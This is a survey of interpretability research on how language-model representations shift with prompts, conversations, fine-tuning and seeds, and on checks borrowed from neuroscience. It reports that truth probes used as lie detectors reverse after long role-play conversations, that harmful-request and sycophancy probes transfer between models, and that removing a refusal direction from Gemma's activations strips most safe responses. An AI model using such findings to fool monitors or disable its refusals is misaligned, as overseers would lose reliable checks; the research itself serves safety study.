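Models learn the counting curve during training, but a prompt can also produce a new arrangement of representations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk between neighbours on the grid. The model had to predict a word that could come next, and the list was its only information about the grid.

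The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages on the first two principal components. After enough steps of the walk, the averages formed the grid. In another version, with the words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on almost opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

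To measure the change without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between linked words:

$$E = \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where h_i is the average activation for word i. Suppose four words linked in a ring sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If every link runs along a side, E is 4. If two links run along diagonals, E is 6. In the model, E reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly.

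This timing suggests that the model uses the new arrangement, but the similar activations may have a simpler cause. Neighbours on the grid also appear next to each other in the text, so their activations may become similar just because they share recent context. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues did find that altering activity along the plotted components affected the predictions. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models that had formed such arrangements struggled to use them, including when they had to apply them several tokens later. A clear grid in the activations is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about the grid.

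### A factual direction that reverses

Ordinary conversation can change representations too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". The probe worked well on new questions when there was no earlier conversation.

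Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of wrong answers. The non-factual answers moved to the factual side of the probe. The probe may have learned to detect the answer that the context called for, which is usually the true one. To rule this out, they retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that its direction had to work for both.

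They tested the new probe on two scripted conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. For general science questions, the probe remained roughly as good as before. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed, and factual answers now scored as less factual than false ones. The model's own answers changed as well:

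| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Only the answers on one topic moved. The direction as a whole had not rotated, because that would have disrupted the general questions too. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, and a story about a model becoming conscious had much less effect than the conversations did. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect to using one the model had written itself. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter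 version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

This is dependence on input rather than representational drift, because the model's weights did not change. The closest parallel is the mice in Sadeh and Clopath's study, whose neurons responded differently to the same film when their arousal changed. With a model, researchers can restore the earlier state exactly by asking the same question in an empty conversation.

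The reversal is a serious problem for using probes as lie detectors, because a monitor trained on short prompts would classify false statements about chakras as factual in the conversation where the model makes them. Interventions can fail too. Pushing the model's activity along a direction that normally makes it answer "yes" made it answer "no" more often after the chakras conversation. The same kind of push still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

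Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most chosen because they were likely to change the model's answers. They also made their main measurements after the model had read the answer, so those measurements cannot show that the factual direction causes the model to answer as it does.

Smaller changes to the prompt also matter. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. These early probes had mostly learned something other than truth. The problem disappeared in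 the middle layers.

For simple facts, prompts that asked whether a statement was correct gave a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one from prompts that only presented the statement. Probes also transferred poorly from easier statements to harder ones. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so information about their truth was present, but in a different direction. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length contributed.

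### Large components and important ones

Researchers usually look first at the directions in which activity varies most, but a model's behaviour may depend on directions in which it varies less. Park and colleagues showed this with the days of the week, which already form a ring in calendar order in language models. They shuffled the seven days into a new ring and gave the model examples of the new links. The first two principal components still showed the calendar order, so a plot of only those two would have missed the new ring, which appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the new order.

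*Representation biases* (2025) describes a general reason for such mismatches. Networks tend to represent easy, linear features more prominently than complicated ones, even when both matter for what the network does. As a result, a network trained on both easy and hard tasks can look very similar to one trained only on the easy task. The two networks do share the easy computation, and the prominent features do influence behaviour, but it is risky to assume that no other features do. Finding the less prominent features may require knowing in advance what to look for.

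Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (trained it further) solely to bring its representations of character counts closer to an ideal helix, a shape they already understood. Although they never rewarded correct line breaks, the model's average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But copying only the helix coordinates from the improved model into the original one reduced the error only to 12.9, so the neater helix alone does not explain most of the improvement.

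A second task, answering questions such as "What month is four months after June?", gave the same result. Training on internal geometry alone raised the model's accuracy from 36% to 73%, but copying the trained coordinates into the original model raised it only to 37%. Copying the 16 directions of greatest difference between the two models recovered most of the gain. The training had evidently changed something useful outside the geometry it targeted.

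Comparing the representations of two networks can also mislead. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weights and no other operations. They showed that similar representations do not guarantee similar functions, and networks with the same function can have different representations, as in the earlier example of a rotated hidden layer. Networks that must withstand random noise in their weights have much less freedom and need representations specific to the task. If large language models face a similar pressure, that might help explain why separately trained models often develop representations with the same shape, although the proof covers only the simple linear case.

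### Shapes and directions that carry over

Some findings do hold when the prompt changes. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) first studied a task quite unlike line-breaking. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence that had a given number of words and ended in a particular word. Three attention heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence remained. Each responded most strongly at a different stage, like the heads with different offsets in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

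The model used the same attention heads when the prompt didn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues showed the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model predicted that the third string would be short as well. In these heads, the target length and the current position lie on two curves that line up when the numbers match, as Gurnee and colleagues had found in Claude. Lengths of random strings, DNA sequences and requested sentences also had similar representations.

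The researchers then searched ordinary text and found that these heads were also active near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles and in tables drawn with keyboard characters. This search addresses the worry about chosen prompts more directly than another hand-picked task would, because the text was not selected to involve counting. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the original Claude study, but results from T-Tech and from Todd and colleagues support the line-breaking curve in other models.

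*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that three mid-sized language models all represent whole numbers on a helix. The helix repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and replacing activity along it changes the models' answers to addition and subtraction problems.

A truth probe can work on a subject very different from the one it was trained on, even though it can fail on harder questions about the same subject. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 in layer 25. When the prompt asked whether each statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0. Arithmetic and geography have few words in common, so the probe had probably learned something closer to correctness than to topic.

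A change of context may affect the representations of different stimuli in a similar way. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compared sessions in which a model inferred a hidden context with sessions in which it did not. When the model inferred the context, a change of context moved the representations of different stimuli in more nearly parallel directions, so one direction could indicate the context for all of them.

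Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found a less uniform pattern for everyday words in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They recorded the representations of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to things such as the feelings or typical situations a word brings to mind. Each word's representation moved in its own direction when the context changed. The largest component of these movements explained only 7 to 15% of their variance, so no single direction could describe the effect of a context.

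The relations between the movements were nevertheless similar across the 23 models Hu and colleagues studied. They predicted how a word would move in one model by taking a weighted average of how other words moved there, with weights based on which words moved alike in a different model. These predictions were clearly better than chance. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge also agreed more closely with the most capable model in the set, although better training data could explain both. The contexts were single sentences, far shorter than the conversations that reversed Gemma's factual direction.

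## How representations differ after retraining and fine-tuning

A deployed language model's weights are fixed, so its representations change only when someone alters those weights. Developers may train the model further, for example by fine-tuning it on conversations. They may also train a new version from scratch, or repeat the same training with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights.

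Further training resembles drift only if the model keeps its old abilities while its activations change. Si and Qin's networks met this condition when training included replayed examples of earlier tasks. Without replay, the recurrent network's activity was nearly uncorrelated between distant checkpoints, but the network had also forgotten the earlier tasks, so this change was not drift. Fine-tuning usually fails the condition too, because it aims to change behaviour. Two models trained from scratch have no earlier state in common, so comparing them is more like comparing two animals than comparing one animal on two different days.

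### Probes on a model's successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained to detect harmful requests can still be used after the model changes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, the starting points for later fine-tuning, using prompts from XSTest. This set of 450 requests includes safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base model: a "distilled" model, fine-tuned on reasoning examples from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and the developer's own chat model.

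He also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated. The table gives these rotations and the probes' AUROC scores.

| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled model: rotation and change in AUROC | Chat model: rotation and change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 35°, −0.003 | 34°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35°, −0.011 | 24°, +0.017 |
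| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31°, +0.003 | 17°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 31°, +0.010 | 17°, +0.006 |

The probes worked about as well as before, despite the rotation. A probe's score depends only on activity along its own direction. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation, or 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, always more than the angles predicted, so part of the rotation was probably in the probes' null space. Under distillation, directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

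AUROC measures only how a probe ranks prompts, but a working monitor also needs a threshold. On a separate set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged harmless requests that sounded harmful 29 to 42% of the time with the base models and 38 to 68% of the time with the distilled models. AUROC on this set changed by −0.015 to +0.053, so the ranking transferred better than the threshold. The probes only modestly outperformed a classifier that used the text alone (0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64), so some of what carries over may be sensitivity to alarming words.

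Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, lose more of their effect than probes do when moved between versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning between versions of the same model. In base models, vectors from the chat or mathematics version gave 28 to 74% of the gain from the base model's own vector. The loss may be larger because a steering vector has to produce activity that later layers can use, while a probe only has to separate two groups of prompts.

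### Sparse autoencoders on changed weights

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the base models processed conversations instead of ordinary text, and by another 2 to 3% when the chat models were used instead of the base models. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, but it would have looked like an effect of fine-tuning if the text and the model had been changed together. Reconstruction worsened very little for the Qwen models, possibly because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

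Reusing an autoencoder on a changed model does not always work. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. In the same test, an autoencoder trained on the base version of the first Gemma 2B reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. The kind of change also matters. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied existing autoencoders to models after deleting some of their weights. For Gemma 3 1B, unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when the researchers used a method called Wanda to choose which half of the weights to delete, and to 7.7% when they deleted the smallest half.

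Reconstruction can be good even when different features are active. Galichin and colleagues looked at the words whose base and chat activations differed most, and found that the features active in the two models overlapped by only 10 to 50%. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. They call this "feature drift", although the model's behaviour has changed too.

The measured change also depends heavily on the measure used. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and found that the cosine similarity between its activations before and after never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a fixed sparse autoencoder, the similarity of the feature activations fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer.

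An example shows how both figures can be correct. Suppose an activation is (10, 2, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 2) afterwards. The cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96, because the first coordinate dominates. Chopra's autoencoders subtract a fixed vector first. If that vector is (10, 0, 0), the remaining activations have a similarity of zero. Language models have a few coordinates with very large values, and Tsatsos declined to interpret raw cosines for this reason. However, autoencoders can exaggerate a change, since a small shift may push a feature across its threshold. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would help show how much of the fall comes from the autoencoders' sensitivity.

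*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed autoencoder to track a model across successive checkpoints. For each feature, it records the change in average activation and checks whether the feature rises and falls with the training reward. Randomness in training the autoencoder cannot create differences between checkpoints, because they all share one dictionary. However, a fixed dictionary can describe change only in terms of directions it already contains.

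### Features that depend on the seed

Training a new autoencoder for each version avoids that drawback, but two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same Pythia 160M activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions used to detect the two features and between those used to reconstruct activations.

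Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run, and many of those were clearly interpretable. A researcher who trained one autoencoder before fine-tuning and another afterwards could therefore find that more than half of the features differed, even if fine-tuning had not changed the network.

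Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It also depended on the type of autoencoder, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then repeated the comparison with other types:

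| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

These shares are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and matched only the reconstruction directions.

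The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. But the unstable features from different runs spanned much the same subspace, so they were not simply noise. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds features along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the whole space, but no feature in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none would count as shared under the 0.7 rule.

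Comparing seeds can also reveal features that only look meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but few features reappeared across seeds. The team also built more reproducible dictionaries by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

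### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids having to match two dictionaries by learning one for both models. Each feature has a single activation for a given text but two directions, d_base and d_chat, which reconstruct the activations of the two models. Researchers compare their lengths:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_{base}\rVert)}\right)$$

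A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests one that exists only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and showed that many of these "chat-only" features are artefacts. The original training method penalises the length of both directions, so it can shrink d_base to zero even when the base model uses the feature a little. It can also represent one concept with two features, one for each model. The researchers tested 3,176 supposedly chat-only features by checking how well a rescaled copy of each explained the base model's activations, and found that most were not specific to the chat model.

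A different training rule that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text largely removed the problem. To test whether the resulting features affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. The method still cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new situations, and Galichin and colleagues' account depends on that distinction.

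Comparing separately trained models is harder. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, but they were not clearly separated from features specific to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model, because standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features. The reserved parts could fill up with duplicates of shared features, so it would be useful to check them with Minder and colleagues' rescaling test.

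### Do separately trained models converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when one learns from images and another from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that model size inflated some of the evidence. Unrelated representations look more alike when they have many units relative to the number of inputs. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match, which is often the only one researchers report, is more likely to be high by chance.

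To correct for both effects, they shuffled which image went with which text and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. If s is the real similarity and c is the level that only 5% of shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

or zero if s is below c. A small pair of models with s = 0.4 and c = 0.25 and a large pair with s = 0.6 and c = 0.5 both score 0.2, although the raw scores suggest that the large pair is more alike.

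Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Centred kernel alignment, a global measure of similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability before correction and 0.45 after. A second measure, the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, still had a correlation of about 0.85 after correction. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

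In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changes both the scale, from local to global structure, and what is measured, from the identity of neighbours to numerical similarity. They therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that both models shared. This overlap also generally rose with capability after correction. When they also required the lengths of shared links to agree, the trend weakened both locally and globally.

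The stricter tests are very demanding. In the middle of the three settings, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets almost no weight, whereas in the most tolerant setting it keeps 91% of its weight. Two models can therefore fail the middle test even if their distances are roughly similar. Rotating a model's activations would not affect any of these measures, so no rotation could remove the remaining differences between models.

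### What alignment can undo

Some changes to a network only relabel its units. In the two-layer network described earlier, the second layer could compensate for any rotation of the hidden activity. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that many current transformers allow less freedom. These models repeatedly rescale their activations and multiply each coordinate by its own learned number. Unless someone merges those numbers into neighbouring weights, the model can compensate only for rotations and reflections that reorder coordinates, flip their signs, or both. Coordinate 17 in one model might therefore correspond to coordinate 203 in another, with the opposite sign.

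Alignment can undo such a relabelling exactly, but only if it includes the coordinates' signs. Sweeney relabelled Qwen2.5-1.5B and moved a small set of fine-tuned weights to the new coordinates. Accuracy was 0.945 originally, 0.944 after the move with the correct signs, and 0.523 without them. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to need no such correction, since models descended from the same base kept 96 to 100% of their coordinates in place. Sweeney could reliably match only 0.5 to 3.1% of coordinates between separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

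A rotation that mixes coordinates can still carry a probe between separately trained models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 unlabelled sentences through pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, then used it to move probes. These results are for probes that follow the difference between two group averages:

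| What the probe detects | AUROC of a probe trained on the new model | AUROC of a transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Truthful answers | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to please the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |

A probe can transfer between models even if their whole geometry does not agree, because it uses only one direction. Transfer may also reduce labelling only slightly. On unsafe requests, a new probe trained on as few as four labelled examples did as well as the transferred one, although on mathematics problems it took 57. Transfer has worked only for reading activity. In preliminary tests, Alpman and Altun's attempts to write rotated activity or weights into another model failed the criteria they had set in advance.

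More flexible alignments matched the 600 sentences better but transferred probes less well, because they shrank some directions more than others, which distorted the direction the probe used. So, as with neural recordings, a close fit on the alignment data is poor evidence that two models represent a property in the same way.

Aligning models' representations cannot correct for differences in the behaviour being probed. Models often gave in to users on different prompts, so a probe that correctly predicted one model's behaviour would be wrong about another's where the two differed. This disagreement accounted for 98% of the average-difference probe's loss on one shared subset of prompts. Across all 300 prompts it accounted for 31%, and the rest came from a poorer match between directions.

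Fine-tuning can also give old features a new role. Galichin and colleagues used the same dictionary of features to describe Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and listed the 64 features in each model that responded most selectively to harmful requests. Only five appeared on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into a direction and removed it from the chat model's activity, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. So the features that controlled refusal in the chat model were mostly not the ones that had distinguished harmful requests before fine-tuning.

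## Which neuroscience safeguards carry over to artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network and still not understand how the network works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, and a simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors without noise.

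Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

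Other transistors changed their activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Dimensionality reduction gave six components, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes. The recordings also covered only the start of three games, so they missed much of what the chip can do.

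None of these problems came from missing units or noise, so a safeguard from neuroscience is worth keeping if the error it prevents can occur even with a perfect recording.

### What full access removes

Neuroscientists work hard to find the same cells again, estimate what unrecorded neurons would add, and separate signals from noise. Anyone with access to a model's weights can skip most of this work, because every unit stays identifiable and repeated runs differ only by tiny rounding errors.

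Repeating a stimulus is also no longer useful, because there is no trial-to-trial noise to measure. Two runs of a language model on the same text have a correlation of essentially 1, whether or not a finding is reliable. A better test is to repeat the measurement with a new prompt of the same kind, because wording, topic and length vary between measurements.

| Safeguard in neuroscience | Error it prevents | Can the error occur in an artificial network? | Form of the check |
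|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cells across days | Lost or confused cells look like drift | Not between versions of one model | None, except between separately trained models |
| Recording more neurons | A small sample hides dimensions | Not if researchers record the whole layer | None |
| Repeating trials | Noise passes for signal | Hardly, since runs repeat exactly | New prompts of the same kind |
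| Comparing dimension with the task's limit | Simple inputs make a network look simple | Yes | Count the prompts and vary them |
| Testing on held-out conditions | An analysis fits one sample only | Yes | New wordings, topics and tasks |
| Surrogate data | Simple properties of the data produce the pattern | Yes | Shuffled labels and untrained networks |
| Within-day baseline | Ordinary variation looks like a change | Yes | Two prompt samples from one model, and several seeds |
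| Causal intervention | Readable information passes for used information | Yes | Replace activity within its natural range |
| Testing old decoders on new days | A decoder fails unnoticed | Only after the weights change | Repeat the tests on each new version |

### Prompts set the limit

Suppose a researcher records one activation vector for each of 40 prompts in a layer with 4,096 units. Subtracting the average leaves 40 vectors that sum to zero. Each one can be computed from the other 39, so they span at most 39 dimensions. The limit would be the same for a layer with a million units. Recording a vector at every word would raise the limit, but words in the same prompt share a context, so their vectors are far from independent samples.

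The limit is even lower when researchers average over prompts first. Averages for the seven days of the week can span at most six dimensions, and averages for 16 words at most 15, however the model represents them. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more informative because it needs only about six dimensions, although its 150 averages could have spanned 149.

The participation ratio usually falls well below the limit. In the approximate formula that Chun and colleagues derived, the term for the number of neurons drops out when every unit is visible. With P prompts and a true dimension of D, the ordinary estimate is then roughly

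$$\frac{1}{PR} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{D}$$

With 40 prompts, a layer with a true dimension of 20 would have an estimated dimension of about 13, and a layer with a true dimension of 200 would have an estimate of about 33. The tenfold difference between the layers would look like a 2.5-fold difference.

Chun and colleagues tested their corrected estimator on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the limited number of sentences made the estimate almost independent of sample size. Correcting for the number of units made no difference, as expected when no units are missing. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, but its pattern across layers was still roughly correct. Comparing layers on the same prompts is therefore safer than comparing raw values from two studies.

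Neural task complexity gives a tighter bound on dimensionality than a count of conditions, because it accounts for how slowly activity changes along each task variable. That works for an arm's movement, which has a duration and a direction. Text has no obvious equivalent. Replacing one word in a sentence may change almost nothing or reverse its meaning, so there is no general distance over which activations stay similar. The bound still applies when the researcher varies a numerical quantity, such as a character count. If activations became dissimilar once the counts differed by about 20, the bound for counts from 1 to 150 would be about six dimensions.

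Estimates of intrinsic dimension are also unreliable for text. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) examined the common finding that intrinsic dimension rises in a network's early layers and falls later. They proved that intrinsic dimension cannot rise if each layer stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor, a condition that nearly all architectures meet. Methods that compare distances between near neighbours must therefore be measuring something else. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, the estimates closely followed how evenly the variance was spread across linear directions.

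Schulte and Rügamer add that a finite set of token sequences produces only separate points, whose exact intrinsic dimension is zero in every layer. Estimates of dimension can still describe the shape these points form at a stated scale. A row of 150 dots, for example, has an exact dimension of zero, but one number is enough to identify each dot. However, researchers should not treat a rise in the estimate between layers as proof that the network has added new variables. A long, thin ribbon looks one-dimensional from a distance, and a layer that stretches its width makes it look two-dimensional, although its exact dimension was two all along.

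### Untrained networks as surrogate data

Researchers can run a stronger version of the surrogate-data test on artificial networks, because they can keep the architecture and inputs while replacing the learned weights with random ones. Any pattern that still appears with random weights cannot be evidence of what the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" regions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper proposes a simple test for claims about networks: run the whole analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

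$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, provided that the real network beats them all.

The choice of comparison changed the conclusions in two of the paper's tests on BERT, an older language model. Probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews beat random guessing in every layer. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

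A probe can do well on a random network because random layers do not destroy their input. "Terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different patterns after passing through them, and the probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the words, so comparison with a random network measures only what training has added.

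Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a test measured how well the explanation identified the words that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

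The range of words that features responded to did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, whereas features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth. A feature that detects a single word can therefore score high for interpretability, and Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness as well.

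The autoencoder needs a baseline too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making targeted changes to the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four standard designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

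One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Under this rule, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature to which it was initially orthogonal, which leaves room for real learning. The results show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but not that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

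### Choices that create a result

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) audited how far analysts' choices shape claims that language models resemble brains. The audit covered 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and four kinds of claim: directions that steer a model towards a concept, neurons tuned to numbers, neurons specific to one language, and a map of the world.

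To steer a model, Wu and colleagues averaged its activations over sentences about a concept such as Paris, subtracted the average for neutral sentences, and added the resulting direction to the activations for other prompts. With a typical set of choices, the effect grew steadily across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, making steering look like an ability that emerges with size. Earlier steering studies had not claimed such a scaling law. Wu and colleagues produced this one to show how easily an apparent law can arise.

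Three choices combined to create the trend. The researchers added the direction at its raw length, which ranged from 12 to 27% of the length of a typical activation and had no clear relation to model size. They measured only the probability of the first word the model would produce, and they fixed the layer and the strength of the push in advance. Correcting any one of these choices removed the significant trend.

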